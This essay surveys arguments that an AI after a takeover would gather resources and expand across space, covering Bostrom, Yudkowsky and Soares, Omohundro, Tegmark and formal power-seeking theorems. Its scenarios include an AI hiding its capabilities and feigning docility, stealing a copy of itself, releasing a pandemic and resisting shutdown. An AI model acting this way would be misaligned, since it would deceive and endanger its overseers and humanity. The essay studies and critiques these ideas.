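# Why Advanced AI Is Expected to Seek Ever More Resources and Expand Across the Cosmos

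## What is expected to follow an AI takeover

An AI takeover is an event or process that leaves AI systems, rather than people, deciding what happens on Earth. Most writing on takeovers deals with whether one will happen and whether people would survive it. Writers who also consider what the machines would do afterwards usually expect them to keep expanding, gathering matter and energy on Earth, then across the solar system, then from star to star for billions of years. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a future of this kind in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did so in the 2000s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark worked out versions of it in the 2010s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described one in a 2025 book. Some of these writers dread this future, while others look forward to it.

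A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. If someone takes a job to pay for a trip, the trip is a final goal and the wages are an instrumental one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an extremely capable machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. He called this thesis instrumental convergence.

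A singleton is a single decision-maker at the highest level, with no serious rival. A world government could be one, but in this literature the singleton is usually an AI. A self-copying probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a rough lower estimate, which Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* (2014) gives as 10⁸⁵ computational operations. That is enough to run 10⁵⁸ human lives as software, compared with the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived so far.

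### Bostrom's four phases

The best-known account of how a takeover might go is in chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom assumes a superintelligence that has no peers and wants to seize power, and leaves why it would want power to the next chapter. He credits it with six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Grace notes that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of global civilization can do. The chapter already includes automated space colonization among the things Bostrom expects technology research to make available.

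Bostrom's scenario begins with the pre-criticality phase, in which researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence, though people still do most of the work. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the system becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement makes the system better at improving itself, and Bostrom supposes a rapid cascade that ends in superintelligence. In the covert preparation phase, the system makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become, perhaps pretends to be docile, and acquires computers, money and human helpers. The overt implementation phase begins once the system is strong enough to do without secrecy, and it then pursues its goals openly and at full scale.

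An AI takeover might end humanity in either of two ways. The AI might attack people at the outset because they could oppose it. If people pose no threat to it, it might instead start building, and they would die as the construction destroyed their habitat. Bostrom imagines the Earth's surface covered, perhaps within days or weeks, in solar panels, nuclear reactors, space rocket launchers, and supercomputing facilities with cooling towers.

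In chapter 7, Bostrom argues that a superintelligent singleton would have reason to develop self-copying probes and send them beyond Earth. He says the likely result is a roughly spherical region of machinery, centred on Earth and growing at some fraction of the speed of light. It would keep growing for billions of years, until the accelerating expansion of the universe had carried everything else out of reach.

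This argument places control of Earth before expansion because it assumes an agent with no rival left to stop it or compete for what it wants. Bostrom makes exceptions for agents that lack cheap space technology, agents that compete with others of similar power, and latecomers who find the accessible resources already taken. His most confident case therefore does not cover a takeover that ends with several AI systems in a standoff.

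He also warns readers not to dwell on the details, which he regards as unknowable. He instead makes the more abstract prediction that a superintelligence would likely rearrange the Earth's resources into whatever structures best serve its goals if it had no peers and people had not put effective safety measures in place beforehand.

Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of the book. Davis doubts that greater intelligence necessarily brings greater power. Bostrom points out that a relatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and he asks whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

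This objection weakens the case for a takeover more than the case for expansion after one. Bostrom defines a threshold of ability above which a patient singleton, careful about threats to its own existence, could go on to take over much of the accessible universe. He thinks the threshold is low enough that humanity already exceeds it. If so, a machine that had somehow come to rule the Earth could spread beyond it without being vastly cleverer than people, given enough time and no opponents.

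### How Yudkowsky and Soares end their scenario

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells a similar story in a different order. The middle part of the book follows Sable, a fictional AI trained by a fictional company, Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable steals a copy of itself from the company, then gathers money and computers. It wants to become more intelligent but holds off, because the usual training method would alter its goals and it cannot yet redesign itself by hand. So it first weakens humanity by causing a pandemic, and it replaces the workers who die with robots under its direction. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself, and it very quickly becomes a superintelligence.

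In Bostrom's version, the leap in intelligence makes the takeover possible, whereas in this one the takeover is mostly complete before the leap happens. Expansion into space comes last in both.

At the end of Sable's story, the machine has molecular factories within about a week, and they may double in number as often as once an hour. Fusion reactors multiply until growth is limited by how quickly the Earth can shed heat, and the machine uses the oceans as coolant, letting them boil. The remaining people die from the heat, or because solar collectors destroy the crops or block the sunlight. The machine turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and probes. The probes take over other stars and their planets, where alien life may die before it produces a civilization. Distant aliens who have built a superintelligence that shares their values survive, but their expansion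 stops at the galaxies the machine from Earth has already claimed. The machine expands without delay because the stars hold finite resources and the galaxies are receding.

In the coda of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares present the details of their takeover scenario as illustration and predict only that humanity loses. They compare this to a game against the chess program Stockfish, in which anyone can predict the result without being able to predict the moves. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, goes somewhat further. It describes the ending as their best guess at what physics permits and says it is "very likely" that the consequences of a rogue superintelligence would reach beyond one planet. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* gives their reason, which is that an AI with many messy preferences would have a use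 for the rest of the universe if even one of those preferences could never be fully satisfied.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize the book for offering parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence, and for devoting one of its three parts entirely to Sable's story. The criticism seems fair when applied to Sable's story, because a story can show that a series of events is coherent but not how probable it is. The same is true of Bostrom's phases. A similar ending in another scenario, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), adds little support. In its "race" ending, AI systems kill nearly everyone and robots then spread through the solar system, but it also has a more hopeful ending, based on roughly the same premises, in which the developers slow down.

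### Tegmark's argument from ambition

Each of these scenarios follows one course of events. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) makes a more general argument that applies to whoever or whatever is in charge. Tegmark compresses the 13.8 billion years of cosmic history into a week. On that scale, the next ten thousand years, with or without a takeover, last less than half a second. He asks what life, biological or artificial, would do with the billions of years after that, and suggests that ambition is "a rather generic trait of advanced life".

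He starts from the premise that a civilization will need resources whether it tries to maximize intelligence, longevity, knowledge or interesting experiences. This gives it an incentive to push its technology as far as physics allows, to make the most of the resources it already has.

But technology can improve only until it reaches the limits set by physics. A civilization close to those limits, a state called technological maturity, could rearrange its atoms into anything it wanted. In *Our Next Billion Years*, a magazine excerpt from the book, Tegmark concludes that such a civilization could do more only by getting more matter, which would require it to expand.

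A civilization could grow enormously before it ran out of ways to use its own neighbourhood better. By Tegmark's figures, digestion releases about one part in ten billion of the energy that food contains as mass. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7%, and gas that falls into a fast-spinning black hole could yield 42%. Strictly speaking, the argument shows that a civilization that always wants more must eventually expand beyond its neighbourhood, but it does little to establish when.

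According to Bostrom, a singleton has reason to launch probes before its technology improves. Because the probes copy themselves, it needs only one successful launch, which makes even resources of marginal value worth fetching. It could improve its technology at home while the probes traveled.

Tegmark adds an argument from selection. If life arises independently in many places, unambitious civilizations become "cosmically irrelevant" while the most ambitious ones take over ever larger parts of the cosmos, so almost all life is eventually ambitious. The argument is about the whole population of civilizations, and it would hold even if whatever ruled the Earth never expanded, since others would take the galaxies. It supports a forecast about machines from Earth only if there are many of them too, some are more ambitious than others, and those differences last.

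Tegmark says nobody knows whether future life will be ambitious, and that it might turn out as complacent as a heroin addict or a couch potato. He passes over this quickly, though it is the weakest point of the argument. Resources are useful "almost regardless" of what a civilization is trying to maximize, but a complacent civilization is not trying to maximize anything. It would have little reason to approach the technological ceiling, let alone look for more matter after reaching it. The argument therefore applies only to maximizers, and it does not establish how many future minds would be.

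### Who expands, and who is glad of it

Tegmark opens his chapter with a sentence from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) about a supercivilization "spreading outward from the sun, converting nonlife into mind". Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and was content for them to succeed it. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected people and machines to merge and spread their intelligence through the matter of the universe. Both writers link expansion to intelligence that keeps improving.

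| Author | Who expands | Why | Does the author welcome it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | The machine descendants of humanity, joined in one supercivilization | Mind keeps improving and extending itself, and turns more matter into mind | Yes, as a parent might |
| Kurzweil | A merged civilization of people and machines | Intelligence grows exponentially and needs more matter and energy to compute with | Yes |
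| Bostrom | A superintelligent singleton with almost any final goal | Resources help with nearly every goal, and self-copying probes make them cheap | No, if the machine's goals are alien to human values |
| Tegmark | Advanced life of any kind, biological or artificial | Aims need resources, technology has a ceiling, and the unambitious drop out of the picture | Yes, with caution and planning |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence that does not share human values | At least one of its goals is never satisfied | No |

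These writers disagree about who should fill the universe and with what goals, but none objects to filling it. Yudkowsky and Soares address readers who wish that the stars would one day be full of "love and wonder and joy", and in Sable's story they mourn that something else gets there first. Kurzweil's scenario barely counts as a takeover by the definition above, because people are part of what spreads.

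### Possible, likely, and the default

The claims that such expansion is possible, likely, or the default outcome are easily confused, but each needs different support.

Whether an AI could settle other galaxies depends on physics and engineering, not on its goals. Tegmark takes it for granted that this can be done after an intelligence explosion, and writes that the key question is how fast it can go. Bostrom's claim that a patient singleton would need only a low level of capability to colonize space is also about what is possible, whatever the singleton's goals.

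The claim that expansion is likely depends on an assumption about motives. Bostrom writes that an "extremely wide range of possible final goals" would lead a superintelligent singleton to acquire resources without limit. Even if he is right, expansion need not be likely, because real AI systems will not draw their goals at random from everything conceivable. Their goals will come from training, instructions and the choices of the people who build them. If these favour satiable goals, which limited resources can fully or almost fully satisfy, expansion could be rare in actual takeovers even if it is common among imaginable ones. Any estimate of how likely expansion is also has to include the chance that a takeover happens and that it leaves a single winner.

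A default outcome is what to expect unless someone acts to prevent it, so it can be unlikely if people usually do act. An unheated house in a Canadian winter freezes by default, but few houses freeze, because people heat them. An outcome can also be likely without being a default in this sense. For example, machines may well go to other stars if governments and companies deliberately set out to send them there.

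Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use the word "default" for outcomes other than expansion. Bostrom calls existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, "a plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the default is losing control of superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Both outcomes could happen without any expansion into space, for example if a machine seized the Earth, killed everyone and then sat idle.

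Expansion does not require an AI takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research institute Forethought, lists several separate challenges, including an AI takeover, a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, and the allocation of newly valuable resources beyond Earth. Human rulers or a functioning democracy could also send out probes.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whom Bostrom credits with pioneering work on the subject, comes closest to claiming that growth itself is the default. In 2008 he wrote of "basic drives" in advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

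### More resources or more intelligence

Accounts of takeover also tend to merge the pursuit of resources with the pursuit of intelligence. This is understandable, because a more intelligent machine can acquire more computers, and more computers can make it more intelligent. But Bostrom discusses the two under separate headings, and he is much more cautious about intelligence.

Bostrom points out that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence, and that thinking takes time, effort and hardware. For example, a sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Greater intelligence becomes extremely valuable in the special case where an agent has a fairly unbounded goal, one that more resources can always serve further, and a chance to become the first superintelligence.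 Both Sable and Bostrom's seed AI meet these conditions.

Bostrom sees fewer reasons to stop acquiring resources, at least for a singleton with mature technology. Such an agent can turn extra matter into computers, backups or defences. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to fortify the planet and to calculate how best to run it.

A machine might expand by sending out probes of a fixed design, without becoming more intelligent. It might also become more intelligent on its existing hardware by finding better algorithms. A civilization at Tegmark's technological ceiling has no better designs left to discover, so it can make further gains only by acquiring more matter.

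## Why resources serve almost any goal

The most general reason to expect machines to spread through space is that almost every project needs matter and energy. Whether an agent wants paperclips or mathematical proofs, it could produce more of them, or produce them more reliably, with more resources. The argument applies to machines that have goals and plan well, even if they are not greedy.

### Omohundro's drives

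In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. The "drives", which designers would have to counteract, are closer to conclusions than to urges. A capable planner works out that something would help achieve its goal, and acts on it.

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that such a robot has reason to improve its own software, because a faster algorithm would help in every later game. It also has reason to write its goal down explicitly and protect it, because a careless change to the software might change that goal. And it has reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for travel and never end up anywhere better. Omohundro argues that a system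 without such faults maximizes expected utility. It scores each outcome by how desirable it is, weights the scores by how probable each action makes the outcomes, and takes the action with the highest total. The robot will also try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged.

According to the talk, more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) would help with almost any goal, and the system has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, uses the example of a chess robot. The robot could use more computers for its calculations, and money for chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks would serve its goal. It does better to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Most resources are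 in space, so the robot has reason to get there first.

This argument gets from chess to other planets in very few steps, and it depends on the robot's goal. The goal is unbounded, since one more win is always worth having, and harm to others doesn't count against it. Omohundro accepts that the argument depends on this, and he thinks designers could counter the drives by giving such systems cooperative goals, backed up by laws.

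The premise about consistency is also open to doubt. Bostrom points out that an agent with slightly incoherent beliefs loses little unless it meets a clever bookmaker, so it may never correct them.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" for these pursuits, noting that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps people get most of the other things they want.

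Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could find uses for far more than the computers it needs to run its own mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world. If it had no peers, it would lack the social reasons, such as status or finding a mate, that often lead people to pile up far more than they need. But the value of a resource also depends on what its owner can do with it. A medieval king had no use for uranium, while an agent with mature technology could use basic matter and energy for almost any purpose, including creating new living things or simulating whole civilizations.

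Much of the argument depends on this point about technology. An agent can have a use for iron or helium even if its goal doesn't call for either in particular. If it wants more of any arrangement of matter, it can make that arrangement from almost any matter.

Bostrom also says a singleton might forgo a technology because its final goal rules the technology out or because it sees a risk to its own stability.

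### Stripping the regions an agent does not care about

Some people find this obvious and others find it absurd. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to make the dispute more precise. One objection they considered was that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone.

Their model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and what it can do there depends on the resources it assigns to that region. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region separately, adds up the scores, and follows the strategy with the highest total. If a region gets the same score whatever happens in it, the agent is indifferent to that region.

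"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a plan a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources to start but eventually returns them all and yields new ones. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but later produce more than they took. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, a cheap lunch is available there, and the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same is true of a region the agent does care about, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

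The Bit Universe is a toy example small enough to work through by hand. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit starts as a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or it can spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose an agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region of four bits, which reads 0000. People live in another four-bit region, which reads 1111, and the agent is indifferent to what happens there. Burning one bit releases enough energy to flip another. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, and it ends up with two 1s. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it can flip all four of its own. It therefore destroys their region, even though nothing there was in its way.

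Now suppose that the agent assigns a value of *w* to each 1 in the people's region and a value of 1 to each 1 at home. Burning two of the people's bits lets it finish with three 1s at home instead of two, so it loses 2*w* and gains 1. It therefore burns their bits if *w* is less than one half and spares them if *w* is more. Even then, it spares them only because they are all already 1s. It would have flipped or burned any 0s, regardless of what the inhabitants thought of them.

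Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already accepts Omohundro's reasoning. Their model is still useful for working out what would have to be true for an AI to leave the Earth alone. Space holds far more energy than the Earth does, but the agent could take both. An optimist therefore has to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields, which is hard when each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. Gains from trade would not protect people for long either, because the agent would trade only while trading got it more than force would.

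The model assumes that the agent knows in effect everything about its world and stands outside it, and it has no proper treatment of rivals. For the question of expansion, the important condition is that the agent must be able to use what it gains to improve something elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe space travel as useful to an agent because it opens up more regions to improve or to use. But once every bit that the agent cares about is a 1, more energy does it no good and the theorem no longer applies. The model therefore assumes that the agent still has a use for more resources, which is the point in dispute when the next resource is another galaxy.

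### Counting the goals that favour power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) asks what share of all possible goals would favour a given action. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward over time as possible.

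"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward an agent could earn from that state onward by acting optimally, taken over many different reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there for good, and the reward there averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. So a state that gives the agent this choice has more power than the shutdown state.

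Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. Suppose an agent could settle permanently in any of 100 states, one of which is shutdown. If one reward is higher than all the others, only one shuffle in a hundred assigns it to shutdown, so an agent that cares about its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown under 99% of the shuffles. They prove more generally that if one set of long-run possibilities contains a relabelled copy of a smaller set, then, under certain conditions, at least as many shuffles favour ending up in the larger set. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

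Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjecture that optimal agents gather resources, and only for agents that give the far future almost as much weight as the present. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The theorems fairly directly support the claim that a machine would resist shutdown, but they support forecasts of expansion across galaxies only by extrapolation.

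### When options cannot be ranked by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and it can rank the possible outcomes in any way. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over the outcomes. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney picks its goals at random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

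If one position lets an agent do everything it could do from another and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the agent's range of options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose that position, and will even accept a small risk to reach it. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power come close to widening an agent's options in every direction, but only on the idealized assumption that they help with every possible end.

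In real choices, gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might have two options for influencing which of ten outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first option, which guarantees that it will be content, while the second gives it an 11/12 chance. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. Nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goal.

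Tarsney concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may have little predictive value. It is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position serves any goal better and positions close to it are almost as attractive. The thesis may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do in a world of many comparable powers, where seeking more power is risky and means giving up other good things.

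An AI that has taken over Earth and has no rivals already has nearly absolute power there. Whether it has more to gain depends on which outcomes matter to its goal. If it cares only about events on Earth, and its hold on the planet is secure, other galaxies add almost nothing to what it can achieve. But if it also cares about what happens in the Andromeda galaxy, it has no power over much of what it wants unless it expands.

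A takeover also makes options somewhat easier to rank. A singleton that launches a probe gives up a little material and keeps nearly all its options. The main risk is that the probes' goals could change along the way and they could return as rivals. Tarsney's results therefore apply more to a singleton than to an AI among equals, provided that the singleton's goal concerns more than the Earth.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

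Something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting it. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's thesis conflates the two. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become a billionaire would take time that Gallow values more, and the attempt might fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to gather resources on the way.

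Gallow then supposes, as Tarsney does, that an AI's desires are random, and asks which choices they would favour. Gallow finds that they favour leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires, and making choices that leave more options later. But the analysis finds no better than even odds that the AI would choose acts that promote its survival or bring it more resources. Gallow concludes that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

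The finding about resources is less convincing over a long series of choices. Suppose an AI could either make a million small changes to the world or use its first move to improve its technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. If we compare one particular plan of each kind, random desires may favour neither. But if the plans that start with better technology can reach far more outcomes, then for most desires the best outcome will come from one of those plans. Gallow's finding about choices that allow more choices later seems to support this, although Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as acquiring resources or power.

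Defenders of the thesis also say that acquiring resources would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so anyone who calls the downsides small is already assuming something about its desires. This is right about a downside such as getting milk late, but less persuasive about using up energy and materials, because a project that produces more of these than it uses increases the agent's supply whatever the agent wants.

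Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, question both sides' use of random goals, since people and training will shape the goals of real AI systems. If so, neither Gallow's results nor the theorems of Turner and colleagues show whether real systems would want resources.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also separates what would help an agent from what the agent will pursue, and then asks how far it will go. The argument that AI will take over depends on what Thorstad calls "catastrophic goal pursuit", the claim that many intelligent agents would probably seek things such as power to the point that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's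 welfare, fairness and the law matter too.

One common argument for the claim starts from misalignment, in which an AI's goals differ from what people want them to be. Thorstad replies that misalignment is a matter of degree. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow humanity. To have such a reason, it would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that harm.

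Researchers have seen goals go wrong in training. One agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks these systems are too simple for us to learn much from them about more capable ones. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

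This exchange is weak evidence because it shows only that the model can recognize a monstrous plan. People who worry about takeovers expect a superintelligence to recognize one too, but doubt that it would care. Thorstad made this distinction in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), and held that anyone who expects machines to lack moral motivation has to argue for it. How models act when they have something to gain is better evidence of whether they care than what they say.

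Thorstad's criticism of the theorems is stronger. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the method used by Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to make an AI retire. Alternatively, a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

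Thorstad also objects to shuffling an agent's values. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, so most shuffles of a decent person's values would favour harming her. Nobody concludes from this that decent people nearly became criminals, because their upbringing did not assign values to actions at random. Training a machine does not do so either.

Turner and colleagues agree that designers will try to choose good reward functions, but they think it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney points out that the thesis would be alarming even if it did not hold for most agents, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Intelligence also may not give an agent moral scruples. Bales and colleagues note that some people in history have threatened large parts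 of humanity without ever rethinking their aims.

Much of Thorstad's argument is about whether an AI would take over at all. An AI that has deliberately seized control has already shown that it will pursue power even when this does others enormous harm. The kind of scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank would hardly keep it from taking lifeless planets, where it would harm nobody. We can infer much less if people handed over control gradually, which Bales and colleagues also consider possible, or if the AI took over only to stop people from switching it off. Even a ruthless takeover of the Earth would not show that the AI wanted anything beyond it.

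### From useful to unlimited

Bostrom defines something as useful to an agent if it raises the agent's chances of success at all. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that such reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The size of the benefit matters a great deal, because a real benefit can still be too small to justify what the agent must give up to get it.

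Suppose an agent must decide how many options to acquire before it learns how good any of them are, and each is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. With *n* options, the best one is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 0.91 for ten options and 0.999 for a thousand. If acquiring each option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.001, it should stop at 31, since the next one would add only about 0.00095. If the reduction is one millionth, it should stop at 999. Another option would always raise the expected value of the best one, but the agent should keep acquiring them forever only if doing so doesn't reduce its payoff.

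The agent in the Bit Universe, by contrast, values each extra 1 as much as the one before, so it can use more energy until it runs out of 0s. Omohundro's chess robot has no such limit, because there is always another game to win. Both agents seek so many resources because of the goals they were given, and no theorem shows that a machine in control of the Earth would have a similar goal.

To conclude that such a machine would seek resources without limit, we would have to show that more resources would still serve its goal after it had taken the Earth and then the solar system, and that each gain would outweigh the resources used, the risk and anything else the machine cared about. Bostrom argues that expansion would take few resources because probes could copy themselves.

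## Whether a limited goal would limit growth

In the part of *The Superintelligent Will* on resource acquisition, Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants only 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources without end, though its goal would seem to require only a little steel wire. He argues that a singleton would give up little to obtain the resources of space and would rarely run out of uses for them.

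Expansion would take few resources because probes copy themselves. Bostrom describes a single launch as a "one-off cost" for a large portion of the observable universe, provided no intelligent life is there already. Even his agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter for computing and defence. He thinks it might keep acquiring matter indefinitely, despite steeply declining returns, because acquiring more would keep getting easier. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly on the website If Anyone Builds It. In their example, an AI that wants only to paint one car red could spend extra energy making sure that the car is red, and then build defences so that nobody can ever paint it blue.

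Defence is a more convincing use of extra resources than planning. A computer the size of the Moon could plan a planet's affairs in extraordinary detail, and it is hard to see what an agent would gain from a billionth such computer. How much defence the agent needs depends on its enemy, and an alien civilization might have a galaxy's worth of weapons. But sending out probes is also dangerous, since some might come back with altered goals. An agent that thinks it is alone in the universe may be safer staying at home with enough equipment to deflect asteroids.

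### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom's paperclip agent makes its 32 clips and then uses more resources to check that they meet the specifications. Each additional batch of tests helps less than the one before, but Bostrom says the agent would keep testing as long as no other action had a higher expected utility and acquiring the resources had no relevant downside for the agent.

The agent will stop using more resources only if using them takes something away from its goal. Suppose it has made its clips and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it made a mistake. Each unit of resources it uses for checking halves that chance, so the first unit reduces it by 1 in 2,000, the second by 1 in 4,000, and so on. If using a unit means giving up a millionth of the goal's value, the agent stops after nine, because the ninth reduces the chance of error by about 1.95 in a million and the tenth would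 reduce it by only 0.98 in a million. If the agent gives up nothing, it never stops, because each further unit still reduces the chance of error.

Even if the agent gives up only a trillionth of the goal's value for each unit of resources, it still stops after 29 units. It acquires many more if the benefit of checking declines more slowly, for example if the chance of error falls to half its original size after one unit, a third after two and a quarter after three.

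| Cost of a unit, as a share of the goal's value | Units used if each one halves the chance of error | Units used if the chance falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 9 | 31 |
| One billionth | 19 | 999 |
| One trillionth | 29 | 31,622 |
| Nothing | No limit | No limit |

Bostrom's one-off launch leaves almost no drawback to acquiring more resources, but for an agent with steeply declining returns, even a tiny drawback could outweigh the benefit. It is unclear, though, what would count as a drawback to an agent that cares only about its clips. Steel and energy don't matter to it in themselves, so it would hold back only if getting them might endanger the clips, say because a careless inspection could bend one or because a probe could return as an enemy. Designers could also write a penalty into the goal by subtracting a small amount for every unit of energy the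 agent uses. The penalty would have to cover the energy used by any machines the agent built.

Most agents would want more than one thing, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one goal in a messy collection to have no limit. But such a collection could equally include a goal that counts against expansion, such as a dislike of risk or a wish to leave some things as they are. Many people who would like more money also want some wilderness to remain. Whether an agent expands depends on how much weight it gives each goal, not on how many goals it has.

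### Impatience

An agent might also care less about the future than about the present. If it discounts the future at 1% a year, a star acquired next year is worth about 1% less to it than a star acquired today. A sphere of probes can't expand faster than light, so new resources arrive too slowly to offset this discount indefinitely, and one might expect the agent to stop expanding at some point.

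In a footnote, Bostrom argues that valuing future resources less than present ones would not limit growth. The gains from a probe launched 100 million years from now would be worth almost nothing today, but so would the material needed to launch it. He says both values shrink by the same factor, up to a constant.

Bostrom is right that the launch date makes no difference. If a launch uses resources worth *c* and brings a gain of *g* after *d* years, an agent with discount rate *r* goes ahead when *g* × e^(−*rd*) is greater than *c*. This condition depends on the delay, which is part of the constant factor that Bostrom sets aside, but not on the launch date. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a gain that comes 10,000 years after the launch shrinks by a factor of e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even if a one-kilogram probe gained the entire mass of the Sun, the discounted gain would be smaller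 than the mass of the probe by a factor of more than ten trillion. The agent would therefore never send a probe on such a journey.

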